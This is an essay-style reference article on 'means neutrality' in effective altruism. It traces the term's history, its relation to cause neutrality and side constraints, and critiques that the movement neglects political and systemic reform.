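# Means neutrality in effective altruism

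## What means neutrality says and where the term comes from

Effective altruism is both a social movement and the project of using evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good with given resources, and acting on the answer. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA press kit*, the movement's first organisations were Giving What We Can, which has invited people since 2009 to pledge a tenth of their income, and 80,000 Hours, which began in 2011 to help people choose careers that do a lot of good. Seventeen people involved in founding the Centre for Effective Altruism chose the name "effective altruism" by vote on 3 December 2011. Members of the movement work on extreme poverty, the farming of animals, the risk of human extinction and other problems. Some donate, while others do scientific research, join think tanks or enter party politics.

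Means neutrality is being open in principle to any permissible method of addressing a problem, and choosing the one that would do the most good. Cause neutrality is the same openness about which problem to work on, with the choice again based on where a person can do the most good. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill called both "core parts" of effective altruism.

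Suppose a doctor has compared the world's problems and chosen to focus on malaria. She can keep her hospital job and give part of her salary to a charity that distributes bednets, at a cost of around $3,500 for each death prevented, according to a figure from the charity evaluator GiveWell cited in *Effective Altruism* (MacAskill and Pummer 2020). She can also retrain to work on vaccines, look for a job in a health ministry, or campaign for her government to spend more on malaria control abroad. If she is means neutral, she rules out none of these options at the start and picks the one she expects to do the most good, even if her training or her friends would lead her to another. Cause neutrality has no bearing on this decision, since all four options address the same disease.

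A person can also be cause neutral without being means neutral. A banker who gives away half his income might move his donations from malaria to farm animals to pandemic preparedness as the evidence changes, but never ask whether he would do more good by leaving the bank.

Neither attitude requires a particular level of sacrifice. MacAskill defined effective altruism as a project concerned with "a given unit of resources" and did not include any claim about how much time or money people ought to devote to it. Means neutrality therefore concerns how the doctor uses whatever she has decided to give.

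### The history of a rare term

Few people have used the term, and most of its history is in a handful of documents. The earliest may be Effective Altruism Concepts, an online reference work that the Centre for Effective Altruism (2016) launched on 5 December of that year and described as something between a reading list, an encyclopedia and a textbook. Its entry on neutrality has two "subcases", one for causes and one for means. It defines a means-neutral person as someone who chooses whichever method does most for her values, "without regard to other considerations". The entry is undated, but its reading list includes a work from 2020, so the surviving version is no older than that, and the definition may or may not date from the launch.

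In January 2017, MacAskill (2017) introduced a journal issue on effective altruism with *Effective Altruism*, which listed openness to many different causes among the community's values but had no matching phrase for methods. On 10 March, the researcher Stefan Schubert posted *Understanding cause-neutrality*, a Centre for Effective Altruism working paper about the better-known term "cause-neutrality". In it, he used "means-impartiality" to mean impartiality about the means to one's moral ends.

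As far as the record shows, MacAskill's 2019 chapter was the first place a philosopher used "means-neutrality" in an argument. He used it against the belief that effective altruism is only about fighting poverty, and again against the complaint that it neglects political change. But even he did not go on to use the term regularly. In their encyclopedia entry a year later, MacAskill and Pummer explained "cause neutrality" as a way of choosing among "possible activities, causes, or problems", so the familiar term covered methods as well.

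The remaining source is the EA Forum, the movement's online discussion site. MichaelA (2020), in *Propose and vote on potential EA Wiki entries*, noted in a 2021 update that the Forum had joined its tags to a wiki, so a single page could be both an encyclopedia article and a label for posts. The edit history of the EA Forum's *Cause neutrality* page records how means neutrality got its own page. The cause neutrality page first carried the text from Effective Altruism Concepts, with both subcases. Then a contributor to the EA Forum discussion pointed out that people can be neutral about many other things: whether to give money or time, whether to back risky projects or safe ones, how widely to spread their donations, and how much a charity spends on overhead. In response, an editor rewrote the page, split means neutrality off into its own page, and added a general page on neutrality to connect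 them.

The EA Forum's *Means neutrality* entry, credited to an editor called Pablo, is one sentence long. It defines the term as the view that "we should select whichever means best promote our chosen ends" and cites only Schubert's paper. Pablo must have written the entry between 30 December 2020, when Schubert made the revision it cites, and 8 July 2022, the date of a version of the Forum's *Cause neutrality* page that links to it.

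A stored copy of the tag page for means neutrality lists no posts. The equivalent page for cause neutrality lists six, including a recorded talk by Schubert and an audio reading of another essay on the list. The empty page suggests that people in the movement seldom use the term "means neutrality". It is poor evidence about the idea, because Forum users may discuss a question at length without attaching this label to it. People in the movement often choose between donating and working directly on a problem, and 80,000 Hours routinely deals with that choice.

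That may be why nobody has defined the term more precisely. The Forum contributor treated "money or time" as a choice of resource, separate from the choice of method. But the doctor who weighs a donation against a change of career is choosing both at once. MacAskill's wording is broad enough to cover choices of resource and of method.

### Means and ends in Schubert's paper

Schubert mainly wanted to clarify the term "cause-neutrality", which he found people using for at least four different things. In doing so, he distinguished two kinds of impartiality that people tend to conflate under the word "neutral". Means-impartiality is compatible with any set of moral ends, whether a utilitarian's or a virtue ethicist's. Moral impartiality is a view about the ends themselves, namely that one should treat all moral patients (those whose interests count) impartially.

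A person can be impartial about means without being impartial about people, or the reverse. A patriot who cares only about his compatriots is still impartial about means if he chooses between tax reform, charity and lobbying strictly by what each would do for them. Schubert gives an example of the reverse, in which someone whose ethical views put the global poor first may still give to a local charity every year out of habit.

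"Cause-neutrality" can therefore be read in two ways. On the reading Schubert took to be more common, a cause-neutral person is impartial in both respects. On the other, impartiality about means is enough. An example found in both the EA Forum entry on cause neutrality and Effective Altruism Concepts shows the difference. If you value everyone's welfare equally, and dementia research is not the most effective way to help people, you should not fund it merely because a relative had dementia. If your values give special weight to the welfare of people with dementia, funding the research might be the right choice. A cause-neutral person could reach the second conclusion only if impartiality about means is enough, because on the more common reading the special weight is already a departure from neutrality.

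MacAskill's version fits the more common reading because he fixed the ends in advance. He took "the good" to be wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally, as a working assumption that the movement might revise. He did not accept every view of the good, because white supremacists could then count as effective altruists. Means-impartiality alone would not exclude them, since a fanatic can be open-minded about methods.

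Schubert's term is also wider than MacAskill's. If wellbeing is the end, then fighting malaria and preventing nuclear war are both means to it, so someone impartial about means in Schubert's sense will choose both causes and methods by their results. This is why he could offer means-impartiality as a reading of *cause*-neutrality. MacAskill's chapter, by contrast, discusses the means of addressing a given problem. Schubert came closer to this in a footnote, where he defined "intervention-impartiality" as selecting interventions within a cause on impartial estimates of their impact. The two ideas still differ slightly, because "intervention" usually suggests a programme, such as handing out bednets or vaccinating children, whereas MacAskill's means plausibly include the job or donation through which a person supports the programme.

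The Forum entry on means neutrality follows Schubert and, read strictly, implies that cause neutrality is a special case of means neutrality. Effective Altruism Concepts lists the two side by side. MacAskill's narrower sense is more useful because it isolates the decision the doctor still faces after she has chosen malaria as her cause.

| Source | What the person chooses | Which ends | Limits on the means |
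|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Altruism Concepts | A method; choosing a cause is a separate subcase | The person's own values | None apart from consequences |
| Schubert | Causes and methods alike | Any moral ends | Left open |
| MacAskill | A method of addressing a given problem | Wellbeing, everyone's counting equally | No violation of side constraints |
| EA Forum | Any means | The person's "chosen ends" | None stated |

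### Side constraints and the case of a useful lie

Effective Altruism Concepts assumes that the reader accepts some form of consequentialism, the family of moral theories on which only the goodness of outcomes ultimately matters. In that text, neutrality means disregarding every other kind of consideration. MacAskill, by contrast, allowed only "(non-side-constraint violating) means". A side constraint is a moral limit, such as a right, that a person may not violate even when doing so would produce more good.

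A fundraiser for a malaria charity might be able to double the year's donations by telling donors that a trial of its programme had gone far better than it did. The donors would otherwise spend the money on themselves. Even after accounting for the chance of being found out and the damage that would do to her charity and others, she estimates, as best she can, that lying would save more lives than honesty. Under the Effective Altruism Concepts wording, she should lie, because the donors' claim to the truth is one of the "other considerations" she is to disregard. Under MacAskill's wording, she would compare only honest appeals and choose the most effective one.

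The example works only if all of those suppositions hold. A consequentialist who gives serious weight to the risk of exposure and lost trust will often reject a fraud based on its expected consequences alone, and then both wordings lead to the same act. But that refusal depends on an estimate of the consequences, and someone who badly wants the money is in a poor position to make it.

MacAskill and Pummer added the restriction in response to an objection: always trying to promote the most good might involve harming people, stealing, lying, or neglecting friends and family, and we have obligations against all of these. They first answered that effective altruism need not fill a whole life, and that an objection to *always* promoting the good is no objection to doing so some of the time. They found this unsatisfactory because it left open that a perfect effective altruist, engaged in the project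 at every moment, would have to break moral constraints. So they added the words "without violating constraints" to their definition. In his 2017 introduction, MacAskill had already denied that effective altruism licenses anyone to violate side constraints for the greater good, and had named honesty and transparency among the community's values. The 2019 chapter mentions a strong norm in the community against reasoning that the ends justify the means.

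The restriction does not specify what the constraints are. Lying and stealing are easy cases, but others are harder. MacAskill asked what someone should do when the most beneficial act would compromise their integrity, and he expected any answer to be controversial. Suppose a tobacco company offers the doctor a very large salary, most of which she would give away. If she believes that working for such a company is wrong in itself, the job is not among her permissible means. If she merely finds the idea distasteful, the job is permissible, and means neutrality counts against turning it down for that reason. Two people can therefore be equally means neutral and still choose from different options, because their moral views differ.

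Schubert took no side on this. He used "impact" as a catch-all that could mean the highest expected value, a cautious rule that gives extra weight to avoiding bad outcomes, or a rule that includes side constraints. The fundraiser who lies and the one who refuses to lie can therefore both be impartial about means in his sense.

### Before and after the comparison

Means neutrality describes how someone begins comparing methods, and it allows them to finish with a firm preference. The doctor may conclude that vaccine research is far better than anything else open to her and work on it for the next twenty years. Schubert similarly wrote that someone impartial about causes should arguably be undecided before comparing them, but that impartiality does not require them to stay undecided afterwards. In the footnote on intervention-impartiality, he extended his remarks to the choice of interventions.

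The principle also doesn't require anyone to spread their effort over several methods. Schubert called spreading effort over several causes "cause-divergence" and building up resources that can serve any cause "cause-generality", and he denied that impartiality entails either. There may be good reasons for both, especially uncertainty, but there are also good reasons to specialise, since expertise takes years to acquire. Means-neutral people could staff an institute that only does research. A funder might divide a budget evenly between research, lobbying and direct aid because of an attachment to all three, rather than because of means neutrality.

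Different people can also compare the same methods and rightly choose different ones. MacAskill and Pummer observed that skills and experience vary widely, and that considering personal fit is consistent with impartiality as long as the reason for considering it is its effect on results. For example, a doctor with laboratory training and a former civil servant may both decide to work on malaria, but the doctor may do more good in a laboratory and the civil servant in a ministry.

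It is hard to tell from the outside whether a preference of this kind is just an old attachment. One test is whether the person would switch if the evidence changed, but past choices alter what the evidence supports. After ten years in vaccine research, the doctor has a lot of knowledge that would be of little use in a political campaign, so a new, honest comparison might well favour the laboratory even if campaigning would have been the better choice at the start. Schubert thought full impartiality about causes was probably out of reach for people, given their biases and the amount of information involved, and treated it as an ideal that they approach by degrees. He added that getting rid of bias also has drawbacks, which beyond some point may outweigh the benefits. The same holds for methods, since a researcher who reconsidered her career every month would get little research done.

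## The argument that doing the most good requires openness to every means

MacAskill's case for means neutrality takes up only a few lines of his 2019 chapter. MacAskill wrote that it follows "straightforwardly" from two assumptions in his definition of effective altruism, maximisation and impartial concern for wellbeing. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. An effective altruist aims to promote as much wellbeing as she can with the resources she has set aside for doing good.
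2. If one permissible means would promote more wellbeing with those resources than the alternatives, someone with that aim will choose it.
3. She therefore cannot reject any permissible means before considering how much good it would do.

Step 3 rests on the fact that removing options cannot improve the best one available. If the doctor has ten permissible ways of fighting malaria and rules out three before comparing them, the best may still be among the remaining seven. But if it was among the three, she will do less good than she could have done.

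The argument applies only to people who aim to do the most good, and MacAskill did not claim that anyone must have this aim. A woman who supports her local hospice because it cared for her father is making no mistake by this reasoning, unless she also believes that she is doing the most good she can. Someone who wants only to do a decent amount of good can stop at the first method that achieves it. The argument therefore depends mainly on maximisation. The assumption about wellbeing also matters because, under it, methods have no value of their own. A person who thinks it good in itself for citizens to take part in politics might prefer a campaign to a donation that would save slightly more lives, but MacAskill's definition excludes that preference.

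### Comparing unlike means

Step 2 assumes that people can rank the means. Researchers can test bednets in a trial, but not whether one more campaigner will get a malaria budget through parliament. MacAskill also counted surveys, theoretical models and careful argument as evidence, and he meant the most good "in expectation", which weights each possible result by its probability.

In *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, Richard Yetter Chappell (2023) argued that anyone who thinks a campaign is a good idea has already made a rough comparison of this kind. If the doctor has no idea whether campaigning would help or harm, it is hard to see why she should do it instead of donating to save a life. Her evidence can be loose; for instance, someone who believes that past civil rights activism greatly improved society can take that as a reason to expect a lot from similar activism now.

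Chappell's point is persuasive against people who want to defend their choice by its results but refuse to estimate them. But a rough comparison may not settle the choice. The doctor's estimates for campaigning and for vaccine research might be so uncertain that she can't say either one is better, or that they are equal. Means neutrality then leaves both options open, and as far as she knows, she loses nothing by choosing the one she would rather do.

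### What it costs to keep every option open

Schubert gave more practical reasons for being impartial about causes, and they also apply to means. People who choose on grounds other than effectiveness may put their effort into something that achieves little, and may stay with it after something better turns up. For example, a charity that has always run clinics may go on running them after a new vaccine has made them much less useful.

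One drawback he saw in impartiality is that a movement may grow more slowly, because many potential recruits don't want to give up a favourite cause. Another drawback, which the argument about maximums leaves out, is the time it takes to compare the options. Suppose the doctor's present plan would do 5 units of good a year for twenty years, or 100 in total, and examining policy work properly would take her six months, in which she would lose 2.5 units. If there is a one-in-ten chance that she would find policy work 50 per cent better, the expected gain from examining it is about 5 units, so she should do it. If the chance is one in a hundred, the expected gain is about half a unit, so she should carry on with her present plan. A means-neutral person can therefore leave many methods unexamined, provided her reason is that examining them is unlikely to be worth the time.

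Considering many means takes less effort for donors than for people who work on a problem directly. Schubert observed that donors can often rely on expert advice, while individuals and small organisations doing direct work need specialised knowledge of their own. A donor can redirect next year's money after reading a charity evaluator's report, but a laboratory scientist who wants to become a lobbyist has to learn a new profession. A movement can also share the work by having one organisation compare careers and publish the results for thousands of readers. The argument for considering many means is therefore stronger for a movement than for any one of its members.

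Personal fit further limits a person's options, although Schubert added that a large enough difference in impact between causes can outweigh a poor fit. In a post for 80,000 Hours (2015), MacAskill noted that many people want to do good only through work they enjoy, and that some of them enjoy well-paid jobs. Those people can donate, so people who are willing to take any career may do more good in jobs that few others want.

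### What effective altruists have done

MacAskill wrote that post to correct the impression that 80,000 Hours was mainly about earning to give, or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. He asked four members of staff, including himself, what share of altruistic graduates from good universities should earn to give in the long term, if they were open to any career. They answered 10, 15, 15 and 20 per cent. He called this a straw poll and said it was not definitive. In his 2019 chapter, where he offered evidence that effective altruists follow their principle in practice, he presented the result as a recommendation that "only about 15 per cent" of such graduates should earn to give.

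The reasons behind the figure are better evidence than the figure. 80,000 Hours heavily promoted earning to give in its early years, when its staff believed that a large proportion of people should do it. By 2015, effective altruist organisations reported that they lacked talent more than money. Some donors could already pay several other people's salaries, and Good Ventures, a foundation with billions of dollars, planned to spend most of its money over the following decades. The staff therefore lowered their estimate, as means-neutral advisers should when circumstances change.

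Soon afterwards, in *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people should earn to give long term*, Hurford answered the same question with about 50 per cent, and perhaps as much as 80, though he was not confident. He and the staff of 80,000 Hours disagreed about how many people the movement needed in each role, and their different answers show how rough such comparisons are.

MacAskill also cited a 2015 survey that asked effective altruists which broad career path they planned to follow. Earning to give was the most common answer, at 36 per cent, while 25 per cent chose research, 13 per cent chose non-profit work and 26 per cent chose "none of these". He concluded that most effective altruists did not plan to do good mainly through donations.

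By the 2024 survey, which had 2,078 respondents, the share earning to give had fallen to 15 per cent. Research was the most common choice at 18.5 per cent, and 14 per cent were still deciding. The size of the fall is uncertain because the new question was about people's main strategy for having an impact through their career and offered more options. The share earning to give had also risen since 2022, when it was 10.2 per cent. Many people who are earning to give donate little. In 2020, when the survey last asked about donations, the median respondent in this group had donated 4.58 per cent of their income, or about $2,000, partly because many were new to the movement.

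The 2024 survey also included, for the first time, a question about people's main approach to doing good in general. Full-time work on an important problem (28.7 per cent), effective giving (26.5 per cent) and building skills for later (26 per cent) were about equally common. Among the most engaged respondents, 42.4 per cent worked full time on a problem and 17.4 per cent mainly gave, whereas among the less engaged the figures were 11.7 and 37.8 per cent. Nobody knows how well the respondents represent the movement, but the results contradict the idea that effective altruism consists of donating. They are weaker evidence of means neutrality, because people who were each attached to a different method would produce the same spread of answers.

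For political work, MacAskill relied on examples:

- **Migration.** A member of the movement ran Openborders.info, a website making the case for far more migration from poor countries to rich ones. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, funded several groups working on migration. The argument was that many people are poor because the law stops them from moving to places where their work would be worth more.
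- **Voting systems.** The Center for Election Science, also run by a member, promotes approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like. Open Philanthropy gave it a grant on MacAskill's recommendation.
- **Cage-free eggs.** Mercy for Animals and The Humane League lobbied large retailers and fast food chains until they pledged to stop buying eggs from caged hens.

The egg campaigns have continued. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's online introduction as it stood in November 2026, the Open Wing Alliance has won over 2,500 such commitments and spared more than 100 million birds from cages. MacAskill credited the movement with sparing 360 million hens in 2016 alone. His figure probably included hens covered by pledges that companies had not yet carried out.

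These examples show that effective altruists use political means, but not how much. MacAskill also broke down Open Philanthropy's 2017 grants, which included $118 million for global health and development and $10 million for criminal justice reform. But he sorted the money by problem, and a health grant might pay for bednets or for lobbying a health ministry.

### Whether maximising licenses any means

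Critics ask why effective altruists would limit themselves to permissible means if they should be open to whatever does the most good. In *Debate about Effective Altruism*, her prepared remarks for a debate with Peter Singer, Alice Crary (2024) raised this objection against longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. In her account, they imagine trillions of future people and conclude that preventing human extinction "might justify almost any means, however terrible". She compared this to how twentieth-century dictators used future utopias to justify atrocities.

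Simple arithmetic illustrates her worry. If the lives of a trillion future people depend on humanity's survival, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million saves a million lives in expectation. Someone who maximised expected lives without any constraints would accept hundreds of thousands of deaths to achieve that reduction in risk.

Singer did not address this charge in his first response. In the transcript of Open to Debate's *Does the Effective Altruism Movement Get Giving Right?*, the host asks what Crary got most wrong, and Singer answers that she failed to appreciate how far effective altruists follow evidence. That does not answer the charge, because someone can have excellent evidence that a terrible act would work.

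MacAskill had given a more direct answer five years earlier. His argument makes an exception for side constraints, so it cannot support the acts Crary had in mind if they violate someone's rights. The movement's norm against "ends justify the means" reasoning also counts against such acts. Other philosophers agree that effective altruism is compatible with moral constraints. Brian Berkey, in *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism*, argued that a person can count everyone's interests equally when deciding where to donate and still believe that she must not steal from a rich neighbour to donate more.

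One critic, writing for the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, replied that even the advice to earn to give uses the end to justify the means, because it defends a career in finance by the good the donations will do. But people often justify ordinary means this way, as when a student takes a dull job to pay for a degree. The objectionable claim is that good ends can justify acts that would otherwise be wrong, and earning to give depends on that claim only if the job itself is wrong.

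A more serious difficulty is that MacAskill added his constraints to the aim of doing the most good rather than deriving them from it, and many effective altruists hold moral theories that give constraints no fundamental place. In a 2017 survey that he cited, 52.8 per cent of respondents leaned towards utilitarianism and 12.6 per cent towards other forms of consequentialism, against 3.9 per cent for deontology, the family of theories that most readily accommodates constraints. Holden Karnofsky, a funder of the movement, wrote in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022) that its members mostly behave well because they are moderate people with good judgement, and that its core ideas offer too little guidance on how to avoid the dangers of maximising. He feared that this good behaviour could become fragile as the movement grew. He argued that even if four in five utilitarian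 members thought their theory supported honesty, the remaining fifth could make the community unusually untrustworthy.

Adding constraints also leaves open who decides what they are. Berkey argued that effective altruists need not take any particular position on rights and constraints, which makes the movement easier to join but leaves members to decide for themselves. The most detailed guidance is in 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, an updated version of the article that MacAskill's chapter cites for the norm. It generally advises against jobs that do serious direct harm, even for the sake of a greater good, partly because of hidden damage to reputation and character and because people are likely to overestimate the benefits. But it allows exceptions when the benefits are about 100 times larger than the harms, with a threshold that can range from 10 to 1,000 times depending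 on the reader's moral views.

In one example, a person earns $200,000 a year in finance and gives $50,000 of it to effective charities. 80,000 Hours roughly estimates that the donations do over 50 times as much good as the job does harm. Because this ratio is below the threshold of 100, the person has to ask further questions, such as whether the people who lose out have consented and whether the harm is a means to the good or only a side effect.

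A threshold of this kind gives little protection against the reasoning that worried Crary. If saving a million lives in expectation counts as a benefit, it is 100 times larger than the harm of ten thousand deaths. The 80,000 Hours ratios do assume that people know the size of the harms and benefits, and the article calls for much more caution when they do not. It also rules out fraud, and rules out violent protest even to draw attention to a possible AI disaster. But the person who wants to act still makes the estimate and judges whether the case is exceptional.

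The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 showed how this can fail. The company had used customers' money to prop up an affiliated hedge fund. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the best-known people earning to give. In *A personal statement on FTX* (2022), MacAskill wrote that the movement had emphasised integrity and common-sense moral constraints for years, and that if customers' money had been misused, Bankman-Fried must have thought himself above them.

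Some effective altruists responded by calling for firmer moral rules. An EA Forum post, *Deontology is not the solution*, argued that this would not be enough. Under a rule against misusing customers' funds, a motivated person can still argue about what counts as misuse, and people could write a rule precise enough to prevent that only after the event. The post suggested looking at institutional reform. A commenter added that FTX had not only made a bad trade-off but had also taken a decision that nobody had entrusted to it. The commenter proposed asking whether one has been given the authority to make such a choice, and whether fully informed people would probably agree with it.

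Those questions would help most if someone other than the person acting could answer them. A company's board or a regulator can sometimes do that. Effective altruism as a whole has no such body because, as Singer said in the debate with Crary, it has no central organisation that everyone belongs to and no creed that everyone accepts.

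## The argument that effective altruism favours some means over others

People who accept means neutrality can still choose badly if their methods of comparison make some means look better than they are. This is the most convincing form of the institutional critique, the objection that effective altruism neglects changes to laws, governments and economic systems. A critic can grant that effective altruists would back a political reform if they thought it would do the most good, but argue that they will seldom reach that conclusion because they trust what they can measure, and the effects of political work are hard to measure.

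Theodore Lechterman (2020), in *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem*, connected this tendency to the movement's admiration for randomised controlled trials, which give a programme to randomly chosen people and compare them with others who go without it. Bednets can be tested this way, but researchers cannot assign people at random to countries with different health systems. In 2018, GiveWell still based each of its top recommendations largely on such trials. Lechterman concluded that telling donors to follow the best evidence in effect steers them towards small programmes, though the largest gains may lie elsewhere. One of his examples is China's agricultural reform, which he credits with lifting 800 million people out of poverty since the early 1980s. The example shows how much a reform can achieve, but it is weaker evidence of what a donor should expect, since the Chinese government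 carried out the reform and a fair estimate would also include reforms that failed.

A preference for measurable results can't be the whole explanation. In *Effective altruism, global poverty, and systemic change*, Iason Gabriel and Brian McElwee (2019) pointed out that effective altruists also work to prevent human extinction, where success would be immensely valuable but confidence is low. They suspected a misguided preference for political neutrality instead, which would violate means neutrality more directly. Rejecting a campaign because the evidence looks weak is at least an attempt to compare results, but a donor who rejects it for being political isn't comparing results, unless she thinks that taking sides would reduce the good she can do.

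Funders can also pass their preferences on to others. According to *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*, an essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, charity raters have pressured animal advocacy groups to change their missions to suit the raters' measures of effectiveness. It is hard to tell how common this is, partly because, as the essay notes, many advocates keep quiet for fear of losing funding.

### Reforms that pay off only past a threshold

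Antonin Broi (2019), in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, looked for the fault in the assumptions of effective altruist research. One of these is diminishing marginal returns, which means that each extra dollar or hour spent on a problem does less good than the one before. The usual reason for assuming this is that people take the best opportunities first. In a talk that Broi quotes, Owen Cotton-Barratt compared this to prospecting for gold, where the first arrivals pick up nuggets from the ground and later ones have to dig. He gave the example of mass vaccination. After the Gates Foundation had paid for much of it, the best options left were less cost-effective. Effective altruists rely on the same assumption when they favour neglected problems.

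Money spent on a campaign for political reform, by contrast, may achieve nothing until support reaches a threshold, because a law either passes or fails.

Suppose ten donors have $1 million each to spend on malaria. If they buy bednets, the first million saves 300 lives and each further million saves 20 fewer than the last, so the tenth saves 120 and all ten save 2,100. A campaign for a national malaria programme would save 5,000 lives, but everyone knows that it needs $8 million and that any smaller sum would achieve nothing. A researcher who advises the donors one at a time will recommend bednets to each of them, because the first donor can save 300 lives or none, the second 280 or none, and so on. If the donors had planned together, they could have put $8 million into the campaign and $2 million into bednets, and saved 5,580 lives.

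Assuming diminishing returns makes the error harder to notice. If three donors fund the campaign and nothing happens, the researcher will expect a fourth million to do no better than the first three, even though each million brings the law closer. Broi added that people who always start with the easiest gains see no need to save money for a later effort and little need to coordinate with other donors.

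He also identified his argument's main weakness, which is that donors usually don't know where the threshold is. Suppose the ten donors think the campaign is equally likely to need any whole number of millions from one to ten. Each million then adds ten percentage points to the chance of success, which is worth 500 lives in expectation, so even the first donor should choose the campaign. If the range is instead one to fifty million, each million is worth only 100 lives in expectation, and bednets are the better choice for all ten donors. In both cases, advice given one donor at a time is correct. Broi's objection is therefore strongest when people know roughly what a reform would cost and no single donor can afford it. He did not try to show that such a reform exists, and he conceded that the assumption might play little part in actual research.

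Easy gains may also make later reform harder. Broi cited the worry that when a charity provides a service, the poor people most likely to lobby their government for a better one turn to the charity instead. Lechterman similarly argued that free bednets reduce the pressure on governments to build working health systems. He noted that GiveWell, in its 2016 review of the Against Malaria Foundation, considered whether donations displace government spending and wrote that it had "little sense of how important a concern this is". But Lechterman gave no estimate either, so the effect could be large or trivial. Researchers who leave it out of a ranking because they can't measure it effectively treat it as zero.

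### What donors could do together

None of the ten donors made a mistake, given what the others were doing. Alexander Dietz (2019), in *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations*, argued that cases like this reveal a gap in the aim of doing the most good as an individual. In his example, two donors can each give to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to very poor people, or to a group that campaigns against immigration restrictions. Each gift to GiveDirectly lifts one person out of poverty. The campaign will succeed only if both donors fund it.

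| | Ben gives to GiveDirectly | Ben gives to the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Ana gives to GiveDirectly | Two people leave poverty | One person leaves poverty |
| Ana gives to the campaign | One person leaves poverty | Millions leave poverty |

If Ben gives to GiveDirectly, Ana does the most good by giving there too, and the same is true for Ben if Ana gives there. If both do so, each has done the most good they could given the other's choice, even though together they could have helped millions. Dietz concluded that effective altruism is incomplete rather than mistaken, and that its members also have a collective obligation to do the most good they can as a group. Meeting this obligation never conflicts with the individual aim, because when both donors fund the campaign, neither could have done better by switching. To meet it, he proposed "team reasoning", in which each person asks what the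 best joint plan is and does her part, provided she expects the others to do theirs.

Brian Berkey replied in 2019 that effective altruism is a social movement rather than a complete moral theory, so its principles can leave out some obligations without being defective. Christopher Freiman was sympathetic to this answer in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?* (2025). Berkey also doubted that Dietz had captured what other critics meant, since most of them think that effective altruists are wrong about what individuals should do. Both points may be right, but they don't help Ana and Ben. They want to do as much good as possible and have missed a chance to help millions, whether or not they were obliged to take it.

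Freiman also offered a practical solution. An organiser asks donors to pledge $5,000 each to the campaign and collects the money only if the pledges reach $10 million. If they fall short, everyone who pledged keeps their $5,000 and receives a $200 bonus. A donor who expects the appeal to fail should pledge anyway, because she will then have $5,200 for GiveDirectly. If the total is nearing the target, she should pledge because her money might complete it. People who care only about the good they do as individuals can therefore fund the campaign without team reasoning.

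The scheme could be expensive. Reaching $10 million takes 2,000 donors, and if only 1,999 pledge, the organiser owes nearly $400,000 in bonuses and the campaign gets nothing. The scheme also requires donors to agree on which reform to support and roughly what it would cost. Broi thought effective altruists already had good reason to talk to one another and plan together, since an individual can increase her impact by arranging a joint effort. He was less confident that they would agree about politics, where effects are hard to predict.

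Dietz considered whether members of Giving What We Can, who had donated about $25 million by the time he wrote, could have done more good by opposing Brexit and Donald Trump in 2016. He did not claim to have found a real case, and he noted that Hillary Clinton lost after outspending Trump by about $370 million, so another $25 million might have changed nothing.

### Measuring the value of advocacy

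Effective altruists who do take up political work may judge it by the wrong measures. Lechterman's example is an Oxfam campaign that persuaded the government of Ghana to spend oil revenue on small farmers. Peter Singer compared the cost of the campaign with the increase in farm spending and estimated a one-year return of 580 per cent. Lechterman pointed out that the government could reverse the policy in its next budget, in which case a campaign with a smaller but lasting effect would have been worth more. He also thought Oxfam had succeeded because it had spent decades building expertise and local partnerships, which its donors would not have funded if they had judged every campaign by its return.

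He supported this with research by the political scientist Steven Teles, who distinguishes between funders who pay for specific results and funders who build organisations for the long term. In Teles's account, from the 1970s to the 2000s liberal funders in the United States became preoccupied with measurement while conservative funders built organisations, which helps to explain why conservatives came to dominate the public agenda. A single historical comparison is weak evidence, because the two sides differed in many other ways. The criticism of Singer's figure doesn't depend on this comparison, because dividing the extra farm spending by the cost of one campaign credits that campaign with everything Oxfam had paid for earlier.

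Lechterman acknowledged that effective altruists could correct this without giving up any principle. Broi noted that Open Philanthropy already practises "hits-based giving", which accepts many failed grants for the sake of a few large successes.

### Objecting to a means that works

Better estimates would remove most of these problems, but they would not answer Lechterman's other argument, about democratic equality. He argued that people who use superior wealth to win a political dispute can wrong their opponents even if they succeed and the policy is good.

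Following the philosopher Daniel Viehoff, Lechterman held that treating people fairly in a debate means setting aside arbitrary advantages over them. Someone with a loud voice should not shout down the other speakers at a town meeting, and a husband who earns more than his wife should not claim the final say at home. Money is the same kind of advantage, because it makes a view easier to spread without making it more credible. Lechterman's main example was school reform in the United States, where the Gates, Broad and Walton foundations spent nearly two decades promoting competition and performance-based evaluation in public schools. Surveys suggest that ordinary Americans are much less keen on market-style reforms than the wealthy are, but opponents of the reforms had far less money to make their case. He worried more about donors who campaign to change policy in poor countries, where residents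 live with the results and have even less money to respond.

Evidence that a campaign works cannot answer this objection and may strengthen it, because a more effective campaign gives its donors more influence over everyone else.

Effective altruists could accept the objection by treating political equality as a side constraint. Means neutrality would then never require a donor to buy unfair influence. But MacAskill and Pummer left open what the constraints are. If political equality is only one good among others, and the good consists of wellbeing, as MacAskill's working assumption holds, then political inequality would matter only where it makes people's lives worse.

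A complete ban on political spending by wealthy donors would be hard to defend, because it would preserve existing inequalities of influence. Freiman observed that animals, the global poor and future generations have little or no political power in a country like the United States, and that money spent on their behalf might make politics more equal. Lechterman allowed a similar exception for donors who counteract other powerful interests, such as tobacco companies marketing in developing countries. The exception is easier to apply to tobacco than to future generations, who cannot correct a donor who misjudges what they would want. Lechterman also suggested paying for poor people to organise and speak for themselves, although outside money can damage a movement's legitimacy and local elites may take over the movement.

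In his view, donors who avoid politics still have power over the people they help. People who depend on a foreign charity for medicine are under the control of its donors, who can withdraw their money when a new ranking comes out.

### Whether these disputes arise within effective altruism

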